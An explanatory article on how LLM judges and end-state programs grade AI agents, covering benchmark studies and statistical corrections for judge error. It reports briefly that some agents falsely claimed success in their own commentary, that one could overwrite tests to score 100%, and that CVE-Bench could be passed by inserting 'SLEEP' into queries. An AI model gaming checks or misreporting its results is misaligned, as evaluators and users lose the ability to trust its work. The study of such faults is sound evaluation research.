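The cereal case comes from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which tested both kinds of grader against people. Four models attempted 351 tasks from five web benchmarks, and six experts labelled the 1,302 runs as successes or failures. The table compares the benchmarks' own rules with some of the judges. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the number of successes each grader would report for every 100 the experts found.

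| Grader | Precision | Sensitivity | Successes reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o, text outline of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, text outline | 68.8% | 81.6% | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text outline | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge design | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. The rule-based checks wrongly accepted fewer runs but missed 44% of the real successes. On WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of ordinary websites, these checks put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o (29.5% against 25.6%), although the experts put GPT-4o ahead by nine points. The GPT-4o judge also wrongly put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, so it wasn't favouring its own model.

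Many of these benchmarks' rules compare text, so they miss some successes for reasons unrelated to end states. One rule rejected "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" because it accepted only the park's name. The experts may also have been lenient. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an expert review 30 runs that AgentRewardBench counts as successes, and the expert disputed eight. If that share held for all the successes, and the rules had rejected every disputed run, the rules' sensitivity would be about 76%.

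The judges' mistakes often came from errors in the agent's own commentary. One agent opened the second item in the first row of a page but wrote that it was the item in the second row, and the judge's assessment repeated the error. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, which the judge also repeated.

### Online-Mind2Web and its successors

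Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a judge for agents on live websites, where the evaluator can't look inside the shop's database. Their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 sites. The judge, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. It lists the key requirements of the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, scores it from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the high scorers.
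3. It reads the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

WebJudge's second step matters because a run can exceed 100 screenshots, which is too many for a judge to follow accurately, while the last screenshot alone leaves out the intermediate steps. WebJudge also excludes the agent's final message, which often contains invented claims.

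When run on OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge's verdicts matched people's on 85.7% of runs across six agents, and the success rates it gave the agents differed from the human-judged rates by an average of 3.8 percentage points. For Operator, the best of those agents, the published rates imply a κ of about 0.66.

Rosset and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and a new judge, the Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier writes its rubric before seeing the run, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each rubric item. It scores the run against the rubric with and without the screenshots to expose unsupported claims, and checks separately for side effects such as an unrequested purchase. The table covers 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent.

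| Judge | Model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

WebJudge does far worse here than in its own study. The agent is different, and these annotators also marked runs as failures when the agent found the right page but reported it wrongly, an error that a judge can't detect if it ignores the final message. Changing the model mostly made WebJudge stricter. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a checklist judge, whose accuracy on a set of hard recorded runs went from 63.4% with Gemini 3 Flash to 62.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

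The Universal Verifier's lead is probably smaller than the table suggests. Annotators labelled each run twice, before and after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. Its κ with their labels was 0.39 for the first set and 0.63 for the second. It rejected 62% of the runs labelled successful in the first set and 35% of those in the second. The table's figure of 31% is much closer to the latter, so the labels used for the table may reflect the verifier's influence.

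Some of the changed labels were corrections, though. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly, and the annotator gave it credit at first, but withdrew the credit after seeing from the judge's output that the filtered results included a cheaper car.

The stricter standard changes the scores considerably. Online-Mind2Web's own judge gave a GPT-5 agent a success rate of 62.0%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 48.6%.

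### Faults in end-state checks

A program that checks the end state gives repeatable verdicts, but its author can choose the wrong thing to check. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven, the grading could misreport success. In seven, an agent could pass without the skill being tested, or fail despite having it. (In one software benchmark, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100%.)

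The checklist for end states covers whether the program accepts every valid outcome, whether it checks things that should stay unchanged, and whether an agent could reach the target by accident. The program that rejects the other box fails the first test, and the one that looks only for Cocoa Puffs fails the second.

τ-bench, which simulates customer service, fails the third. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct end state is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. That agent scores 38% overall, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o at 35%.

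Zhu and colleagues call this an overestimate of 38%, which is true of the silent agent. An agent that read the rules and refused the request earned its pass, so its score may be barely inflated. Both agents leave the database in the same state, but anyone reading the conversation could tell them apart.

In another benchmark, CVE-Bench, agents try to break into web applications. One attack is to make a database pause and infer its contents from the delay. The grading program checked the database's log for the command `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This flaw raised scores by 32.5 points.

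WebArena, like SWE-Bench Pro, can err in both directions. Zhu and colleagues found that it overestimated success rates by 1.4 to 5.2 points, partly because its LLM judge accepted empty replies when the right answer was "N/A". Compared with the experts' judgments in AgentRewardBench, however, WebArena's rules put four agents' success rates 4 to 24 points too low.

### Judging a tool call before it runs

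Some evaluators grade an agent's calls to software tools without running them. A call, such as `book_car(vehicle_id="657356933")`, names a tool and fills in its arguments. In *AgentJudgeBench*, six judges scored sequences of calls for 3,808 requests, and a program scored the same sequences by comparing them with the expected ones. The benchmark reports how close the two sets of scores are, with 100% meaning they are identical.

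On the hardest requests, without the expected calls in the prompt, the paper reports that all six judges fall between 77% and 82%, but the averages for the five models that wrote the calls range from 70.6% to 84.3%. The judges differ by no more than about four points for any one model, so the result depends more on which model wrote the calls than on which judge is used.

The program is also a limited standard because it checks the names of arguments but not their values. A call with the right fields and the wrong vehicle still gets full marks.

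Showing the judges the expected calls lowered GPT-5.4's average score by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. The researchers attribute this to excessive reliance on the reference. But when they supplied expected calls from an unrelated request, Gemini's scores stayed within two points of those with the correct calls. If Gemini had been following the reference closely, its scores should have fallen much further. Perhaps the change in the prompt lowered the scores, regardless of what the reference contained.

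*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did check the values. In one case, the vehicle ID above was correct. It appeared at character 2,946 of an earlier 8,560-character search result, but the judge's prompt included only the first 1,000 characters. All four judges shown in the example rejected the ID.

The test covered seven judges, each with its pass mark set so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. On one set of multi-step tasks, the judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the source had been cut than when the value was visible. On another set, the gap for correct default values was 14 to 51 points, even though nothing was cut and the tool's description stated the default.

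In a controlled test, Ma and colleagues moved the correct entry in a list past the point where the judges' input was cut off and left a wrong entry visible. Judges scored a correct value higher than a wrong one 92% to nearly 100% of the time when the correct entry was visible, but only 40% to 49% of the time when it was hidden, where chance would give 50%. Three of the four judges could also take the complete history as input, and with it they scored the correct value higher at least 98% of the time.

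Their remedy is to have a second model read the complete history, without seeing the proposed value, and write a note on what the value should be and where it comes from. On the test with hidden entries, this brought all four judges to at least 98%. But when the researchers put a wrong value into the note, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two of the three benchmarks. The judges were open models of up to 27 billion parameters and two specialised scoring models, so stronger judges may be misled less by a wrong note.

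### What each kind of evidence can reveal

A record shows what the agent tried to do, which may differ from the result found in the end state. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent editing a file. The log proves that the agent typed the new text, and a screenshot may show it on the page, but only reading the stored file shows whether the agent saved the change.

| Error | Record of actions and screens | End state |
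|---|---|---|
| Left the cereal in the cart | Visible | Visible |
| Edited a file without saving it | Easy to miss | Visible |
| Submitted a form that the server rejected without a warning | Not visible | Visible |
| Bought a toaster as well | Visible | Visible if the program checks other orders |
| Opened private messages along the way | Visible | Usually not visible |
| Told the user the wrong price | Visible if the record includes the page and the message | Not visible |
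| Did nothing when asked for something impossible | Visible | Looks like a correct refusal |

A judge can miss an error that is visible in the record. Lù and colleagues asked a GPT-4o mini judge to flag actions with possible side effects. Only about 7% of its warnings matched the experts' labels, and it missed between a quarter and two-thirds of the real cases, depending on what it saw of the page.

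Some failures are not the agent's fault. If a login wall blocks a purchase after the agent has chosen the right product, the end state is a failure even though every step was sound. The Universal Verifier therefore scores the agent's conduct and the result separately.

### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge with access to the agent's computer can both check the end state and read the record of actions. After the agent has finished, VeriCUA explores the applications and folders, writes a list of requirements, and picks a check for each, such as opening a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot. It can use the agent's own report to decide where to look, but never as proof. It can confirm a requirement from one reading of stored data, but needs two separate checks to reject one. If the evidence is inconclusive, it abstains.

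Sun and colleagues compared it with a judge given only the recorded run and with a checking program that a model writes for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. The table counts abstentions as rejections.

| Tasks | Measure | Judge of the record | Generated program | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps | Accuracy | 78.4% | 82.4% | 90.5% |
| | Failures accepted | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
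| Desktop (OSWorld) | Accuracy | 73.4% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| | Failures accepted | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| Scientific software | Accuracy | 71.6% | 76.9% | 86.4% |
| | Failures accepted | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% |

The published rates imply that about 24% of the scientific runs succeeded, so rejecting every run would have been 76% accurate. The judge that read the record of actions did worse than that, and the generated program did barely better. The program often checked the wrong place because the model that wrote it had never inspected the software. VeriCUA's caution left 18% to 30% of runs without a verdict, and on the scientific tasks it led VeriCUA to accept fewer of the successful runs than the generated program did (60.0% against 72.5%).

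The correct labels in this test came from the benchmarks' own end-state checks, so the results show how well VeriCUA agrees with those checks, including when the checks are wrong.

For *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the end states of many tasks by replaying the agents' actions, then gave judges tools to inspect them. Across 155 tasks in search, data handling and office software, the tools raised the judges' F1 score by an average of 0.13, to 0.72. The researchers left out shopping and travel searches because prices and pages change too quickly for a repeatable test.

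### Live websites

An end-state check on a live website can go out of date, just as a reference answer can. OSWorld includes tasks in the Chrome browser, and its checks look for particular elements on real pages. By 2025, changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that Zhu and colleagues examined. They estimate that this lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks were also 28% of the total, so the estimate is probably an upper limit. The score would fall that far only if the agent would otherwise have completed all 13.

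The tasks also expire. Xue and colleagues randomly sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection, and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated solutions. They promise to replace expired tasks in Online-Mind2Web with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but it means that scores from different years cover different tasks.

A judge that reads a saved record avoids broken page elements, since the screenshots show each page as it was. It still needs the date of the run to interpret a phrase like "next Friday", and if it opens the site to check a price, it sees the current price rather than the price at the time of the run. Self-hosted copies of websites don't change, but WebArena has only six, compared with the 136 live sites in Online-Mind2Web.

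The judge could correct the Porsche result because the cheaper car was in a screenshot. If that car had been on a results page the agent never opened, the record would not have shown it. Someone checking the live site a month later might find that the car had been sold.

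## How judge errors distort a score, and how to correct for them

Evaluators usually turn a judge's verdicts into a pass rate, such as the share of bookings that an agent completed. If p is the true share of correct answers, the judge's errors change that rate in a predictable way:

observed pass rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

A system's score includes both the correct answers that the judge accepts and the wrong ones it accepts by mistake. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. A system that is right 60% of the time then scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. A system that is right 70% of the time scores 69%, so a ten-point gap in accuracy becomes a seven-point gap in score.

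The amount of shrinkage depends on sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's index or J, which is 0.7 here. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, so its pass rate is the same however good the system is. This judge's two kinds of error cancel out when a system is right two-thirds of the time, so worse systems score too high and better ones score too low.

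### Why uneven errors matter more than average ones

If the judge has the same error rates for both systems and J is above zero, the better system still scores higher, given enough answers. If the error rates differ, the ranking can reverse. In the table, sensitivity is fixed at 0.9 and specificity varies.

| Specificity for the weaker system | Specificity for the stronger system | Weaker system (true rate 60%) | Stronger system (true rate 70%) |
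|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 62% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 70% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 70% | 69% |

The judge in the last row makes fewer errors than the one in the middle row but ranks the systems in the wrong order. A judge's average accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its rankings are right.

Self-preference is one source of uneven error, and a system's method or style can be another. In the solar-cell study, Claude Opus 5.5 was far more lenient towards the system that could query the database. That system was also the best, so these errors would have exaggerated its lead rather than reversed the order.

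*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which judges reversed the ranking of two models. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points ahead, but the judges' verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The judges' J was only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Self-preference can't explain the reversal, because Gemma 4 underrated a model from its own family.

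### Recovering the true rate

Solving the formula for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen derived in 1978 for disease screening:

p = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed rate of 62% becomes (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 60%. Lee and colleagues, in their paper on reporting judge evaluations, apply this correction to LLM judges. Experts label a sample of answers as right or wrong, and the judge grades the same sample, which gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge then grades the full test, and the formula corrects its pass rate.

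The corrected rate is uncertain because the test and the labelled sample are both finite. Its variance is approximately:

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + p² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

Here r is the observed pass rate, n is the number of verdicts in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of answers the experts labelled wrong and right. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Collecting more verdicts shrinks only the first term, so it can't make up for a small labelled sample. A low J makes the whole expression larger.

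Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels differently. Suppose experts accept 120 of 200 labelled answers and the judge accepts 124. The judge is two points too generous on the sample, so the method subtracts two points from its pass rate on the full test. A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test − judge's pass rate on the sample)

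Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate based only on the experts' labels. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest variance, which is about 0.7 for the judge in the example and close to zero for a very poor judge.

### Ten thousand verdicts or 200 labels

The next table compares these methods for a system that is right 60% of the time. The judge grades 10,000 answers and a separate random sample of 200, which experts also label. The 95% margins are approximations from the formulas and assume that the sample has the expected mix of right and wrong answers.

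| Method | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 62% ± 1.0 | 59% ± 1.0 |
| Expert labels only | 60% ± 6.8 | 60% ± 6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 60% ± 6.9 | 60% ± 3.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% ± 5.3 | 60% ± 3.2 |
| PPI++ | 60% ± 4.9 | 60% ± 3.1 |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but with the weaker judge that interval excludes the true rate. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the weaker judge's 10,000 verdicts add no precision beyond what the 200 expert labels give alone. With PPI++, the estimate is as precise as one from about 390 expert labels when using the weaker judge, and about 940 when using the better one.

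Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats using the same labels for a direct human evaluation. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the correction to win, and higher still if the true rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

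The correction was also tested on human-labelled Chatbot Arena comparisons. Each of 100 random splits used a tenth of the comparisons to estimate the error rates of the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and the rest to test the correction. For each of six models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits. The intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

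The same approach works for scales with more than two ratings, which is useful when a judge bunches its ratings in the middle. In a simulation of 1,000 conference papers with six possible ratings, 250 deserved a "weak accept". The judge gave that rating to about 312, and the correction brought the estimate down to about 265. The correction repairs the overall distribution of ratings, but it can't identify which papers were rated wrongly.

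### When the labelled answers differ from the test

Both corrections assume that the labels are right. If the labels come from a test suite that rejects good programs, the corrected score will also count those programs as failures. Both methods also assume that estimates from the labelled sample hold for the test data, but they differ in which quantities must stay the same.

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge overestimates or underestimates the score by the same amount, on average, in the labelled sample and the real test. But that amount depends on the share of answers that are right. Suppose the labelled questions are easier, so that 80% of the answers are right. The first judge in the table would then accept 76% of the sample, an underestimate of four points. Adding four points to its 62% on the real test gives 66%, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected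 score. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 60%, because it assumes only that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

Neither correction works if the judge's error rates differ between the labelled answers and the test, which is likely when the labelled answers are older. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 answers had changed, the judge gave the outdated system 100 instead of 80 and the up-to-date system 80 instead of 100. If the experts labelled only answers to older questions, the judge might agree with them every time. Its sensitivity and specificity would then both appear to be 100%, so the corrected scores would still be 100 and 80, and the wrong ranking would appear to be verified.

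One remedy is to label answers from the same period as the test and estimate the error rates separately for each kind of question. On the 20 changed questions, the judge accepts every outdated answer and rejects every current one, so its sensitivity and specificity are both zero. The formula then turns the outdated system's 20 passes into failures and the other system's 20 failures into passes, which gives the correct totals of 80 and 100. This works because a judge known to be always wrong is as informative as one known to be always right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also proposes estimating error rates by group, but in a different statistical model. A developer who knows which answers have changed could instead put the current answers in the judge's prompt, which would prevent many of the errors.

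### One correction for two systems

Expert labels are expensive, but estimating a judge's error rates on one system's answers and using them for every system can make the comparison worse if the rates differ. In the example where the weaker system appeared to lead by 70% to 69%, correcting both scores with a specificity of 0.8 gives 71.4% and 70%. The false lead grows because the formula divides it by J, which is less than 1.

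Fiedler's biology results show the same effect on a larger scale. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The true lead was 4.8 points.

| Method | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17 to −8) | −11.5 (−17 to −6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one labelled set for both systems | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −21.8 (−34 to −12) |
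| Rogan–Gladen, a labelled set for each system | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −6.6 (−64 to +35) |
| PPI++, a labelled set for each system | +14.9 (+6 to +24) | +13.7 (+4 to +22) |

Only PPI++ got the order right, but its estimates were too high. With a judge this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the expert labels, so the labelled questions probably happened to favour Gemma 3.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system and checking whether the values differ before applying the same correction to all of them. The values clearly differed in biology. In maths, the intervals for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points when the two models were nearly equal.

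A judge can have the same J for two equally accurate systems and still give them different scores. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.8 for one system, and 0.8 and 0.9 for the other. J is 0.7 for both, but if both systems are right 60% of the time, their scores will be 62% and 52%. A developer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

### When a new judge replaces the old one

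Changing the judge can change a score even if the system being tested stays the same. In the sample-size table, the score falls from 62% to 59% when the better judge replaces the weaker one, although the system is right 60% of the time in both cases. Someone tracking the uncorrected score would think the system had got worse.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compares four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on fixed sets of answers to see how much judges improve from one version to the next. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a significant gain after correction for multiple tests, and both were steps from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, another set of paired answers, the largest Qwen3 was no more accurate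 than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%).

These results describe the judges' accuracy, but the score a judge gives a system can change even when the judge's accuracy hardly does. On a system that is right 60% of the time, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 is 86% accurate. Swapping the two rates lowers the judge's accuracy only to 84%, but it lowers the system's score by ten points.

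*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger change at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and pupils. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's judges, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate to confirm that only the measurement had changed.

A developer can prepare for a change of judge by saving a set of answers with expert labels. The labels don't depend on the judge, so the developer can run a new judge on the saved set to get its error rates without more expert work. Regrading older test answers with the new judge shows how much of a change in score comes from the judge.

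### Google's audit and its limits

In October 2026, Google set out a three-part method for auditing judges, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*:

1. **Stability:** give the judge the same output several times and measure how much its scores vary. Google treats large swings as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous.
2. **Agreement with experts:** compare the judge's verdicts with expert decisions, using a measure that corrects for chance.
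3. **Several judges:** use a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Also run at least two models on the same output and look for disagreements, which may show that a judge has deteriorated.

The second check would expose the lenient judges described earlier, but a single κ for all systems together can't show that a judge is harsher on one of them. The developer could detect this by using the same expert labels to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system. The third check can miss errors that models share. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, panels that mixed model families were less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors had been independent.

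### When faults are rare

When faults are rare, most of a judge's flags can be wrong even if its error rates are low. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a serious fault, and a judge flags 90% of faulty answers and 1% of good ones. Among 100,000 answers, it flags 90 faulty ones and 999 good ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct.

Correcting the fault rate is also difficult. If the judge flags 1.1% of good answers rather than the assumed 1%, the observed fault rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the true fault rate. Measuring specificity that precisely would take tens of thousands of labelled answers.

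MagicSchool had this problem with judges that each looked for one kind of fault, such as unsafe advice, excessive praise or a truncated reply. Over six months, 2.5 million checks produced 140,000 flags, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. Analysts review the flags to decide whether to change the product, so false alarms leave them less time for real faults.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes to 21 of these judges:

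- **Panels:** for most faults, the same judge grades an answer up to five times, and the system raises a flag only if every run finds the fault. It stops at the first pass, which keeps the cost low.
- **Models:** the team chose the model separately for each fault. GPT-5.4 often did best on checks of structure and maths, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tone and teaching.
- **Rubrics:** many of the new rubrics tell the judge to pass doubtful cases, to ignore isolated lapses, or to assess the whole response instead of failing it over one item on a checklist.

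The original and revised judges each reviewed 2,482 artificial cases. Flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while confirmed faults among them rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that were right, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The revised judges also caught all 570 severe faults in a separate set used to check that they hadn't become too lenient.

The two precision figures are not strictly comparable. Fixed rules dismissed many of the original flags, so the first audit may have missed some real faults, while people checked all of the later flags. But even if the original flags had included all 43 faults, their precision would have been only 1.1%, so the improvement is real. Rohlfs and colleagues also chose the new settings using the same cases, so precision might be lower on new ones. They didn't test the changes separately, so we can't tell from their results which one helped most.

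The severe cases don't show how many milder faults the judges now miss. If a judge spots a fault in 80% of runs and the runs are independent, five runs will all spot it only 33% of the time. Repeated runs of one judge tend to give the same verdict, so the real loss is probably smaller. Rohlfs and colleagues accept the loss because separate safeguards protect users in real time, and they warn against using the unanimous rule for those safeguards.

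The changes didn't work for five other judges, which had to check whether a response followed all the instructions in a conversation. Their best versions still flagged between 2% and 21% of the artificial cases. Rohlfs and colleagues now think it would be better to choose the most important instructions and build a separate judge for each.
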